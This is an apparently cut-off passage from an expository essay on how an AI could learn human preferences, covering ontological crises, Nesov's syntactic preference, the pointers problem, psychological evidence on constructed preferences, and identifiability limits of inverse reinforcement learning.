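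Roko and Dai disagreed about how often an agent would face such a crisis. Roko argued that an agent is smaller than the universe, so it must use an approximate ontology and will have to restate its goals each time it finds a better one. Dai replied that a short formula can define preferences over an enormous domain, just as a short program can define an endless list. The agent might then struggle to calculate what its preferences imply, but they would keep their meaning. On this view, the hard translation happens only once, from vague human preferences to exact ones.

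### De Blanc's translation between models

De Blanc's method translates a utility function from an old model into a new one. It needs a map, φ, that gives for each new state s the probability that it corresponds to each old state t. The utility of the new state is the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities:

U_new(s) = Σ φ(t given s) × U_old(t), summed over all old states t.

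Suppose an old model of medicine has only two states for a patient, alive (worth 1) and dead (worth 0). Doctors then learn to keep a patient's heart beating after the brain has stopped working, a state the old model lacks. If φ maps this state to "alive" with probability 0.7 and to "dead" with probability 0.3, the new state's utility is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. The agent would prefer it to any state worth 0.6.

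The calculation treats 0.7 as a risk, although nothing about the patient is uncertain. The number measures how well one description fits in place of another, and a close fit doesn't guarantee a similar value. The calculation also assumes that the old utilities covered everything worth caring about. If the new model reveals two kinds of patient who both map to "alive" with probability 0.7, the calculation gives them the same utility, even if the difference between them ought to matter.

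De Blanc looks for the φ that lets each model stand in for the other as well as possible. Translating a new state into the old model, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the result back should give the same prediction as using the new model directly. In symbols, φ⁻¹T₀φ should be close to T₁ for every action, where T₀ and T₁ give the old and new models' predictions and φ⁻¹ is a second map, from old states to new ones. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree about what the agent will observe. A program adjusts both maps to minimise the total mismatch, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another.

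De Blanc tried this on an agent whose model of the world is a corridor with four positions and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right, and can detect only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten runs produced the map in the table. The last column, which is not in de Blanc's paper, shows what the same map would do for an agent whose goal was to stand in the old third position.

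| New position | Old position it maps to | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the old third position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For the original goal, the method gives the obvious answer. For the other goal, its answer is much less obvious, since the agent would head for position 4 and regard the middle of the corridor as about half as good. The third position might have mattered because it was two steps from the left end, in which case the right answer is new position 3. The utility function did not record why the third position mattered, so the method cannot take the reason into account.

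De Blanc also required φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of the states. So if "happy" and "pretending to be happy" played exactly the same part in the old model's predictions, the method could not distinguish them. De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it covers only models with finitely many states, takes too much computation for large ones, and assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions never change.

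### Nesov's syntactic preference

In comments on LessWrong, Nesov proposed defining preference without describing the world at first, to avoid translating between pictures of the world. The proposal starts by treating the agent as a program on an ordinary computer. Whatever the laws of physics turn out to be, the program receives inputs and produces outputs, so there is a definite set of policies it could follow. A *syntactic preference* is a ranking of those policies.

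Nesov then imagined placing the agent's program inside every possible "world program" and working out what each policy would lead to there. This turns the ranking of policies into a ranking of sets of outcomes, with each set containing one outcome for each world program. Logicians do much the same when they write down formulas first and give them an interpretation later. The method doesn't require deciding whether any of the world programs is the real world.

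A small program for Ana's commute shows how this works. Its input is a green or red light, and its output is "walk" or "bus", so it has four possible policies. Suppose its syntactic preference ranks them in the order of the table. That ranking does not mention weather. Now add two world programs in which half of all days are dry. In one of them the light is green exactly when it is dry, and in the other its colour is random. With Ana's earlier utilities of 1 for a dry walk, 0.7 for a bus and 0 for a wet walk, the policies have these expected utilities:

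| Policy, best first | Light matches the weather | Light is random |
|---|---|---|
| Walk on green, bus on red | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Always take the bus | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Always walk | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bus on green, walk on red | 0.35 | 0.60 |

The ranking fits the first world program but not the second, where always taking the bus is best. If Ana averages the two, the ranking fits whenever the first has a weight above 0.4. So the ranking of policies depends on an opinion about the world, even though no such opinion appears in it, and many different opinions produce the same ranking.

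Decision theorists usually start with a list of possible states and outcomes. *Constructive Decision Theory* (Blume, Easley and Halpern, 2009) instead starts with a ranking of simple programs, such as "if the broker recommends IBM, buy 100 shares of IBM; otherwise buy Google". It proves that if the ranking satisfies a consistency condition, there are states, outcomes, probabilities and utilities that reproduce it. In the paper's basic setting, none of these is unique. One example fits any probability above one half and any utilities that put the two outcomes in the right order.

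This supports Nesov's claim that a ranking can come before a world. But it also means the ranking alone may not show what the person cares about. Two people could rank every available program identically, one because she thinks rain is likely and the other because he hates getting wet.

### Wei Dai's objections

Dai thought the proposal worth exploring but doubted that it could capture Dai's preferences, which seemed to depend on what reality ultimately is. Dai suspected that reality consists of all possible mathematical structures, and could not say what to prefer until somebody had worked out exactly what that meant. Nesov replied that the designers of a machine should be lazy and leave such questions to it. The machine would investigate the nature of reality as Dai would, and this process would define Dai's preference even though nobody yet knew the result. That is a good answer if the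 process is definite. If Dai could reach different conclusions depending on which book Dai read first, somebody would still have to decide which investigation counts.

Dai also asked how a ranking of policies could separate real preferences from the effects of limited computing power or faulty hardware. A 1982 experiment discussed by Blume and colleagues illustrates the problem. People chose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, and 18% preferred radiation when told how many patients survived, but 44% did when the same results were given as the number who died. A ranking of programs can represent both answers, because "90 of 100 live" and "10 of 100 die" are different strings of symbols. To treat the difference between the answers as a mistake, the theorist has to add an axiom that the two descriptions are equivalent.

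Nesov replied that people care about consequences in the world, and a machine's hardware is part of the world. A machine with the right ranking would therefore act to keep its hardware in order. This reply addresses faults that arise in the machine later, but not errors already present in the person whose preferences it received. Nesov later accepted that a policy alone probably does not determine a preference, because many different programs produce the same behaviour. It might be necessary to look at how a person works inside.

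Dai asked how anyone would be better off if the machine copied what people do, since it might just simulate people who then start building another machine. Nesov answered that the machine would look for the best policy according to the preference rather than copy anyone's policy, and that it would be better at this search than a human. But Nesov had no method for extracting a syntactic preference from a person, only ideas "too vague to usefully share".

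Dai therefore wondered why this should be easier than writing human preferences down, and suggested that researchers could perhaps find out how people carry their preferences from one ontology to another and program a machine to do the same. Nesov thought human preferences were too detailed to write out by hand, and did not see how anyone could check that a simplified version was good enough. Nesov knew of no clearer place to start than policies, which were at least familiar mathematical objects. That seems a fair claim. The proposal replaces the question of what the world is made of with one about programs, but anyone working out which policies Ana's concerns favour has to face the original question again.

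### Preference as a definition

In a later post on what Nesov called *ambient control*, preference is a set of axioms rather than a ranking. The agent reasons in a formal theory, such as arithmetic, to which Nesov adds two constants, A for the action the agent actually takes and U for the utility that actually results. The agent's program defines A, and the separate preference axioms define U.

An agent can control a constant if the constant's value depends on how the agent chooses. Suppose A is the output of the agent's program, and the axioms define U as 50 if A = 1 and 70 if A = 2. The agent tries to prove statements of the form "if A = 1, then U = 50", which Nesov called moral arguments. It proves this one and "if A = 2, then U = 70", then outputs 2 because that gives the higher value. U was always 70, but it has that value because of how the agent chooses.

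The agent must not learn its action too early. In logic, "if A = 1, then U = 1,000,000" is true whenever A is not 1. An agent that had already proved that A = 2 could therefore prove this too, and would then output 1, wrongly expecting a million. To prevent this, Nesov limits how much the agent can prove before it acts. The wording of the definition matters for a similar reason, since an axiom stating only that U = 70 would give the same number but would not help the agent compare its actions.

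Here the agent has to find its own utility function, which decision theorists normally give it at the start. It looks for a function F for which it can prove that F(A) = U and that F gives a definite utility for every possible action. The axioms can refer to any mathematical object, including ones that no program computes, so this is the most general of the proposals. But the domain is no easier to choose for a real person. If Ana cares about her brother, somebody has to write axioms that pick him out from everything else in a mathematical structure.

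### The pointers problem

Wentworth considers the same difficulty for a machine that tries to help someone. He models the person as an ideal reasoner who maximises expected utility. Such a person mostly cares about *latent variables*, which are things they infer rather than observe directly, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. To the person, these variables feel like pointers to real things. The *pointers problem* is to find what, if anything, they point to in the world or in another agent's model.

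The machine can use either the person's model of the world, which may be wrong, or its own better model, which may not contain the things the person cares about. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not merely to believe that they are. It is hard to say what the machine should do for this person if there are no ghosts.

Asking people to rank possible worlds does not solve the problem. Wentworth imagines a machine that shows somebody pictures from different worlds, including one where a genocide is happening in a country that rarely makes the news. If the pictures don't show the genocide, the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. If a few do show it, the machine may learn only that people dislike seeing mass graves on the news. Asking people to rank the machine's actions also fails when they can't foresee the effects or lack the concepts to judge them.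 Someone living before modern science, for example, could not have judged a plan for genetic engineering.

Vanessa Kosoy's review of *The Pointers Problem* noted that its question is close to de Blanc's, except that the translation is from a person to a machine instead of from an agent's old model to its new one. Kosoy sketched an answer in which the agent has a loose, permanent model of the things it cares about. Every more detailed theory the agent might come to believe includes a map from the theory's states to this permanent model, and the agent scores a state by what it maps to. The mathematics resembles de Blanc's, but the maps are there from the start, so a new theory causes no crisis. The drawback is that the permanent model has to be vague enough to fit any theory that might turn out to be true.

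In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) worked out when a translation is certain to exist. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make the same predictions about some observations but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's variable must account for everything the observations have in common. Alice's variable is then guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, whatever his is, if and only if each observation alone determines hers. Bob might use the first observation as his variable, or the second, so Alice's must be recoverable from either. The theorem still holds approximately when the conditions hold only approximately.

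Temperature passes the test. If a gas has settled to an even temperature, you can work out that temperature from any one of several widely separated parts. Once you know it, you can't learn anything more about one part from the details of another. This helps explain why de Blanc's temperature-controlling machine might keep its goal after it stops using classical physics.

Happiness is less promising. If Ana's brother hides his misery in letters but not on the telephone, the letters alone do not determine how he feels, and the theorem gives no guarantee for that pair of observations. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a suitable variable does not always exist, but they are encouraged that people, and different AI systems, seem to arrive at similar concepts in practice. Critics reply that current systems all learn from human photographs, text and code, so the similarity may reflect their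 training more than the world.

Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, considered what a machine should do when a human concept doesn't translate neatly into its own concepts. Many psychologists think that depression is a group of symptoms that reinforce one another, with no single underlying condition. A machine might understand every symptom and have no concept of depression. The people it serves still want to be rid of depression, and it should not settle for convincing them that they are cured. Demski suggested that the machine use whatever model people would trust to keep track of the things they care about, just as a patient can believe that a psychiatrist understands depression better than they do.

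Ghosts are harder, because there is nothing real to keep track of. One commenter thought the loss would usually be minor, because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts, so someone who stops believing in them will go on protecting their family. Demski had in mind a person who was honest and loyal only to please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there were no ghosts, they might not know what to do, and might not trust their own first reaction. A machine could predict that reaction perfectly and still fail to predict what the person would want after thinking it over.

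## Do people have settled preferences, and can they know them unaided?

Someone who stops believing in their ancestors' ghosts has an unusual reason for not knowing what they want. Experiments suggest that people can be just as unsure about bets, wine and computer keyboards, and that a small change in the question often changes the answer. Many psychologists conclude that people form a preference when asked for it, rather than recalling one they already had, and call the result a *constructed preference*. If most of Ana's preferences are like this, a machine that asks her what she wants may help produce the answer it records.

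### Choosing and pricing

In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described what researchers now call *preference reversal*. Their participants considered pairs of bets with similar average payouts. One bet in each pair, the P-bet, gave a high chance of a small prize, and the other, the $-bet, gave a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the P-bet but put a higher price on the $-bet.

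Taken at face value, these answers form a cycle. Suppose Ana chooses the P-bet, but says it is worth €7 to her and the $-bet is worth €9. Then:

P-bet ≻ $-bet ∼ €9 ≻ €7 ∼ P-bet.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the psychologists' methods had caused the effect. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they varied those methods, but the reversals remained. They even concluded that paying people according to their answers made reversals more common, though later researchers have questioned how Grether and Plott measured this.

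López-Pérez and Spiegelman (2024), in *Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals*, had 325 people in Madrid and Montpellier choose between the bets in three pairs and also price each bet. In one pair, the P-bet offered a 29 in 30 chance of €8 and the $-bet a 10 in 30 chance of €24. A computer then picked one pair and one of the two tasks, and each person played the bet they had chosen or priced higher. In 17% of cases people made the usual reversal, choosing the P-bet but pricing the $-bet higher, and in 7% they did the opposite. Two thirds of the participants never made the usual reversal, and fourteen people made a quarter of these reversals.

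Random error could explain much of the gap between 17% and 7%, because these participants chose the P-bet about twice as often as the $-bet and so had more chances to make the usual reversal. They reversed at similar rates, after about 27% of their P-bet choices and 23% of their $-bet choices. Forgetfulness doesn't seem to be the cause, because people who kept a written record of their answers reversed more often than those who didn't (19% against 14%). Scores on tests of reflection and mental arithmetic did not predict reversals either.

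Other experiments show a clearer bias. In *The causes of preference reversal*, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman traced most reversals to people overpricing long-shot bets. Because a price is a sum of money, people give more weight to the size of the prize when naming a price than when choosing. On this account, choosing and pricing give Ana two different rankings, not one circular ranking. This violates *procedure invariance*, the principle that a ranking should not depend on how somebody asks for it.

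The same thing happens with delays. In *Preference reversal in intertemporal decision making* (2024), people offered a smaller sum soon or a larger sum later chose the smaller one 74% of the time, but bid more for it only 31% of the time. A machine might therefore model Ana as impatient if it learned from her choices, but as patient if it learned from her bids.

### Framing and arbitrary anchors

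The survival figures that made radiation look worse than surgery were an example of *framing*, in which two descriptions of the same facts lead to different choices. The best-known example is a problem that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1981, in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600. Another group chose between 400 people dying for certain and a one-third chance that nobody would die. Both pairs of options are the same, but 72% of the first group chose the certain option and only 22% of the second did.

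This result replicates well. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (2023) estimates the effect at about 0.6 standard deviations. The Many Labs project, which repeated well-known experiments in many laboratories, got the same figure, and a survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries found a similar one. An effect of this size would roughly correspond to 65% of people taking the certain option under one wording and 35% under the other.

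Missing information cannot be the whole explanation for the framing effect. Defenders of settled preferences can object that the two wordings do not give quite the same information, because "200 people will be saved" leaves out what happens to the other 400, so some readers may take it to mean at least 200. But DeKay (2026), in *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, removed this difference and still found the effect.

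Unlike framing, which changes how people see the options, an *anchor* is a number that has nothing to do with them. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. Each student wrote down the last two digits of their social security number as a price in dollars, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay. Some of these answers led to real purchases. Students whose digits were in the top fifth would pay $56 on average for a cordless keyboard, compared with $16 for those in the bottom fifth.

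Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and nearly all valued the rare wine above the ordinary one. Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people start with a range of acceptable prices. A student might be willing to pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the ordinary wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If she agrees to $25 for the ordinary bottle, she then has to value the rare bottle at more than $25 to be consistent. Her later answers will be orderly, but they will all depend on an arbitrary first one. Somebody who remembered every choice and cared about transitivity would never violate it, even if they had no preferences to begin with.

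This is a problem for anyone who hopes to recognise a real preference by its consistency. But the evidence that anchors have such large effects on prices is weaker than the evidence for framing. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* repeated the procedure and found very weak effects with common goods and none with bets. Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), in *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, describe the research on prices as inconsistent, although anchors reliably change people's estimates of factual quantities. So a random number may not be able to triple what Ana would pay for a keyboard.

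Even a modest effect matters to a formal theory, because a machine that chooses between gambles needs the strength of Ana's preferences as well as their order. The students nearly all agreed on the order of the products but were much less certain about the amounts.

### Choice blindness

In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to choose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked why they had chosen it. In three of the fifteen rounds, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead, as *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* describes. *This is the person you selected* (Sauerland, 2014) reports that people missed 308 of the 354 swaps at the time. Some praised features that only the face in their hand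 had. When the experimenters described the trick, most people were confident they would have noticed it.

This effect, *choice blindness*, can carry over into later choices. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, had 40 people choose between the same pairs of faces twice, and swapped some photographs after the first choice. Without a swap, people chose the same face again 93% of the time. After a swap this fell to 57%, and to 44% when people had not noticed the swap. Earlier studies had often found that people come to like what they have chosen, but the choice might have reflected an existing liking that the first rating had measured badly. In this study the experimenter decided which photographs to swap, so the swap itself must have caused the drop.

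When nobody interfered, people repeated their first choice 93% of the time, so on that evidence alone their preferences would have looked stable. Handing them the wrong photograph lowered the repeat rate to about 50%, as expected by chance.

It is less certain that people are blind to the swaps. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version in which people could notice a swap without telling the experimenter. Forty-one people choosing between colour photographs pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time, and afterwards picked out 83% of those they had let pass. Their pupils also widened at swaps they did not mention, which is a common sign of surprise. Some said they thought they had pressed the wrong key, and others took the swaps to be part of the experiment. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had knowingly made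 up reasons for choosing the picture on the screen.

Another 23 participants, who saw black-and-white faces like those in the original experiment, later picked out only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. So some people may have failed to notice the swaps, or forgotten them. The later test is also an imperfect measure of what people noticed, because they took it after learning about the swaps. People may also behave differently when a person rather than a computer gives them the wrong picture. Still, the experiment makes it much harder to infer from people's silence that they don't know what they chose.

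The evidence is mixed on whether people are better at noticing that a choice has been swapped when they care about it. Grassi and colleagues cite experiments in which people were quicker to notice swaps on topics they felt strongly about, and in which children detected about 85% of swaps between familiar brands of chocolate. But *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* did not find that personal relevance helped, and in Grassi and colleagues' own experiment, a chance to win money did not help either.

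### Constructed, discovered or stable?

People who favour the constructed view can cite all four kinds of experiment. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec go further and argue that people sometimes don't know whether an experience is good or bad, even after sampling it. Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply the constructed view to AI in *Constructive Alignment*. They argue that asking about a preference helps to form it, so every method of finding out what people want also influences them.

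Plott drew a different conclusion from the same research. In 1996 he proposed that people do have consistent preferences, but need practice, incentives and feedback to discover them in an unfamiliar situation. If he is right, their early answers are poor evidence of what they prefer.

Some of the evidence supports this. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, studied people who made repeated decisions with feedback, both in markets and outside them. Collins and James (2015) note that Grether and Cox made reversals less common, which Grether and Plott's earlier changes had not done. In some experiments with repetition and feedback, the two kinds of reversal have become about equally frequent, as they would if people made random errors around a settled preference.

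In other cases, one answer looks better informed than the other. Ariely and colleagues describe a study of two imaginary politicians, one who would bring 1,000 jobs to a district and one who would bring 5,000 but had a conviction for drunk driving. People who saw only one of them rated the first more highly, but people who saw both preferred the second. Without a comparison, it is hard to know whether 1,000 jobs is a lot. Most people who saw only one politician would probably accept the comparison as a correction to their rating.

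Anchoring is harder for Plott to explain. Ariely and colleagues played an unpleasant 30-second noise to 132 people, then asked some whether they would hear it again for 10 cents and others whether they would for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, everyone then named the lowest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. Those who had started with 50 cents asked for about 60 cents on average, while those who had started with 10 cents asked for about 40. They all knew what the noise was like, and the difference persisted as they heard it again. Plott's defenders could answer that nine rounds is not much practice, or that this market gave people no reason to revise their prices, but the theory becomes impossible to test if they always ask for more practice.

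The evidence for settled preferences is strongest on broader questions. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into short-term wants, practical goals, commitments that form part of a person's identity, and abstract values such as security or benevolence. They regard the values as relatively persistent, though even these can change over a lifetime and between generations. Attitudes to risk are also relatively persistent. When the same people are asked several years apart how willing they are to take risks, their answers usually agree moderately well. In 2017 Renato Frey and colleagues compared 39 measures of risk-taking in about 1,500 adults and found that people's descriptions of themselves were much more consistent, both with one another and over time, than their choices in laboratory gambles.

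Laboratory tests are also poor at identifying people who choose consistently. Nitsch (2022) examined measures of consistency in eight datasets with over 1,600 participants in total and found that the measures had low reliability, so a person who looks rational in one session may not look rational in the next.

Both sides can be right about different things. Ana may have valued her independence for twenty years and still have no settled view on how much salary she would give up for it. If so, a theorist could identify her general concerns fairly well but would find the trade-offs between them much less definite. Unfortunately, most hard choices depend on those trade-offs.

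### Asking oneself

People who work out their preferences for themselves can go wrong, because many decisions depend on how they expect to feel, and psychologists have found that people often predict this badly. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues reported in 1998 that assistant professors expected to be much less happy for years if they failed to get tenure, a permanent academic post. Yet former assistant professors who had been denied tenure were not reliably less happy than those who had received it. The researchers argued that people overlook their own ability to come to terms with bad news.

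Linda Levine and colleagues replied in 2012 that researchers had often exaggerated people's errors in predicting their feelings. Participants predicted how they would feel about an event, but researchers later asked how they felt in general, when they may have been thinking about something else. People's predictions are more accurate when both questions are clearly about the event.

A bad forecast does not always mean a mistaken preference. If Ana wants a professorship only because she thinks it will make her happy, finding out that it won't should change her mind, but the forecast matters much less if she wants to do the research whether or not it makes her happy. To correct her errors, a machine would have to know why she wants the professorship, and she may never have asked herself that.

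Philosophers have suggested that people should work out what they believe or want by considering the world rather than looking inward. Gareth Evans observed in 1982 that if someone asks whether you believe there will be a third world war, you think about the state of the world. Alex Byrne and others have applied a similar idea to desire. To find out whether she wants a job, Ana considers the pay, the work and the people, and asks whether the job is worth wanting. If it is, she can usually conclude that she wants it.

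This account describes a lot of ordinary deliberation well, and it explains how people can know what they want without a special inner sense. But what people want can differ from what they judge to be worthwhile. A smoker may want a cigarette but think it not worth having, and someone who is depressed may think it worth seeing friends but have no desire to. This is a serious objection for everyday preferences, but it matters less for Nesov's formal preference, which concerns what a person would endorse on reflection.

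The bigger difficulty for a formal theory is that this method does not distinguish discovering a preference from forming one. When Ana decides that a job is worth wanting, she may be finding out what she already wanted or making up her mind for the first time, and the two will feel much the same to her. If neither of two jobs is more worth wanting than the other, thinking harder will not reveal a ranking.

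### Too many outcomes to compare

Another reason Nesov thought people cannot find their formal preference by consulting themselves is that the things it ranks are too large for anyone to understand. An experimenter can ask a yes-or-no question in English, but the question has to leave out nearly everything about the futures it refers to, so some of the preference is lost even if the person answers without making a mistake.

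Suppose we describe each life Ana could lead by a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether she lives near her brother and whether she owns a car. Each extra feature doubles the number of possible lives, so 30 features give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion.

Ranking N outcomes without ties means picking one of N × (N−1) × … × 1 possible orderings. A comparison has two possible answers, so it isn't guaranteed to rule out more than half of the remaining orderings. Three yes-or-no features, for example, give eight possible lives and 40,320 orderings. Fifteen comparisons can distinguish only 2¹⁵ = 32,768 orderings, so a method that always works needs at least sixteen.

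| Yes-or-no features | Possible lives | Comparisons needed for a full ranking | Weights needed if features simply add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 16 | 3 |
| 10 | 1,024 | about 8,800 | 10 |
| 30 | about 1.07 billion | about 31 billion | 30 |

At one comparison per second, without sleep, Ana would need about 970 years to get through the last row. That figure assumes her preferences are transitive, so that most comparisons follow from others. Otherwise she would have to compare every pair, and there are more than 500 quadrillion.

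Assuming that preferences are transitive can lead to serious mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can turn it up by one setting, which hurts only negligibly more, and receive $10,000. He prefers each step to stopping, but may end up in so much pain that he would give back all the money to return to 0. An interviewer who asked only about neighbouring settings and inferred the rest by transitivity would rank the most painful setting first.

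The obvious shortcut is to assume that the features add up. Each feature then has a weight, and the value of a life is the sum of the weights of the features it has:

U = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀x₃₀,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is not. Thirty numbers now rank all billion lives. But this works only if a feature is worth the same whatever else is true. A car is worth much more to Ana in the country than in the middle of a city, and no single weight for the car can represent that. Allowing every pair of features to interact adds another 435 numbers, and allowing every combination brings the total back to about a billion.

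The thirty weights depend on an assumption about how Ana's preferences work, which she has not confirmed. It might be a good approximation, since many features of a life probably interact little. A few hundred well-chosen questions could test it for some combinations of features, but they could not rule out an important interaction among features that nobody thought to ask about together.

A full ranking may also be more than anyone needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that someone who knows she prefers one object to four others does not have to rank the other four. Finding the best of a billion lives would take about a billion comparisons, instead of 31 billion for a full ranking. But the lives a machine will be able to bring about are not known in advance, and Nesov wanted an answer for every level of power. Nesov also wanted to rank policies, which are even more numerous.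 If an agent could face a billion different situations and had two actions in each, the number of its possible policies would have more than 300 million digits.

### An unknown preference or no preference?

Nesov's critics accepted that people cannot rank a billion lives, but drew a different conclusion. In one exchange on LessWrong, an opponent described actual human preference as an incomplete network of comparisons with cycles in it, and doubted that there was one correct way to turn it into a ranking. Even a cycle of three preferences can be broken in three places, and each break leaves a different ranking. The opponent argued that anyone can observe only whims, and that people would show the same reversals however elaborate the questions became.

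Nesov replied that errors in a signal are not part of the signal. People recognise some of their own answers as mistakes, and would not want a machine to treat them as correct by definition. The right answer to a question about preference is therefore distinct from the answer a person gives. The opponent asked how to tell the two apart, and compared formal preference to an ideal market price behind the prices at which people actually trade. Most people doubt that such a price exists, no matter how noisy actual prices are.

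When Ana hesitates and changes her answers about what she prefers, there may be only one answer she could settle on, or there may be no underlying preference to find. These cases are easy to confuse from outside. A theory of preference should explain how they differ and what evidence would show which one applies to her.

The experiments suggest a way to test whether Ana already had a preference. She probably did if she reaches the same answer after starting from several different anchors and learning about the options in different orders. If her answer still depends on the anchor however long she thinks, she probably did not. Agreement with her own earlier answers is much weaker evidence, because she may only be remembering them. Someone still has to decide which kinds of learning and reflection to allow, because behaviour alone cannot settle what counts as a mistake. Some influences, such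 as drugs or a persuasive AI, could also lead her to the same answer from every starting point for bad reasons.

The practical objection from the emulation debate, that people can only reason from the preferences they have access to now, applies here too. Ana cannot reason from preferences she has not discovered, and others could use claims about what she "really" wants as an excuse to overrule her.

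Nesov can accept most of this. Ana's present preferences include a wish to correct some of her mistakes, so starting from them still allows corrections. The disagreement is about how far the corrections can go. A student who learns that a social security number affected their valuation of a keyboard has good reason to withdraw the $56 figure, but may have no better figure to replace it.

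## Can preferences be inferred from behaviour or from the brain?

If Ana cannot say what she prefers, a machine might still work it out by watching her. Economists have long inferred preferences from purchases. AI researchers have a more general method called *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function that would explain the policy somebody already follows.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

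The method needs a list of the situations a person can be in, the actions open to them, and the chance that each action leads to each new situation. It also needs an assumption about how rewards lead to behaviour. Most versions assume that people are *noisily rational*, which means that they usually take the best action and take worse ones less often the worse they are. In symbols, a person in situation s takes action a with a probability π(a|s) proportional to e raised to the power Q(s,a), where Q is the total reward they can expect after taking that action. It follows that, for any two actions a and b,

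log(π(a|s) / π(b|s)) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,b).

Suppose Ana walks to work on 73% of dry mornings and takes the bus on the rest. The natural logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1, so if she is noisily rational, walking is worth about one unit more to her than the bus. A program repeats this for every situation, adjusting the reward function until it predicts her behaviour.

*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how economists and AI researchers separately arrived at almost the same mathematics. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%. In an earlier study of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the method correctly predicted nearly 80% of the routes held back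 for testing.

Driving suits the method well because drivers mostly want to arrive quickly and safely, and few knowingly take the same wrong route every day.

### What a rational person's behaviour leaves open

Even if Ana never made a systematic mistake, her behaviour would fit many reward functions. Suppose she gets 5 points for being in the park, which she enters by a gate near her house. With a discount factor of 0.9, those points are worth 4.5 to her as she leaves home. An observer could equally suppose that she gets 4.5 points for going through the gate and nothing for being in the park. She would walk to work on the same days either way.

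The general rule, which Andrew Ng and colleagues published in 1999, is that one can take any function h that assigns a number to each situation and replace the reward r(s,a) with

r(s,a) + β × (average h of the next situation) − h(s),

where β is the discount factor. A rational person's behaviour stays the same. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the proof that this ambiguity remains however much data the observer collects in one environment.

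The difference matters once the environment changes. If the council diverts the path so that the gate leads to a main road, someone who liked the park will take the bus, and someone who liked the gate will go on using it. An observer can therefore tell which one Ana liked by watching what she does after the change. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof that two environments are enough to recover the rewards, up to an added constant, if actions have sufficiently different effects in the two environments.

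That proof assumes the observer knows what Ana believes about the effects of her actions. If her beliefs are unknown too, the observer has much more to infer than the data can determine. With ten situations and two actions, her policy consists of ten numbers, but by Rawat and Rust's count, her rewards, beliefs and discount factor consist of 211. Observers can make progress by assuming some of these in advance. For instance, researchers studying professional tennis players assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and could then infer what each server believed about where to aim. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines what an observer can still predict about an AI when both its rewards and its beliefs about the world are unknown.

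In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues studied these ambiguities for each common kind of data, such as demonstrations or comparisons between two stretches of behaviour. They worked out exactly which changes to the reward function would leave the data the same, and which of those changes matter for a given purpose. For example, confusing the park with the gate does no harm if a machine only has to predict Ana's commute this week, but it does if the machine is redesigning the park.

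Skalse and Alessandro Abate also proved in 2024 that a very small error in the assumption about how people choose can cause a very large error in the inferred rewards. The program gives no warning of this. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) explains that when people do not decide in the assumed way, the calculation still returns a definite reward function, but it may not match their actual one.

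### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Suppose Ana is on a diet but eats cake instead of fruit on 90% of evenings. Fitting a noisily rational model to her choices gives cake a value 2.2 units higher than fruit, because the natural logarithm of 0.9/0.1 is 2.2. If she is giving in to temptation, this estimate wrongly treats a regular lapse as a strong preference. Another year of the same behaviour would only make the estimate more precise.

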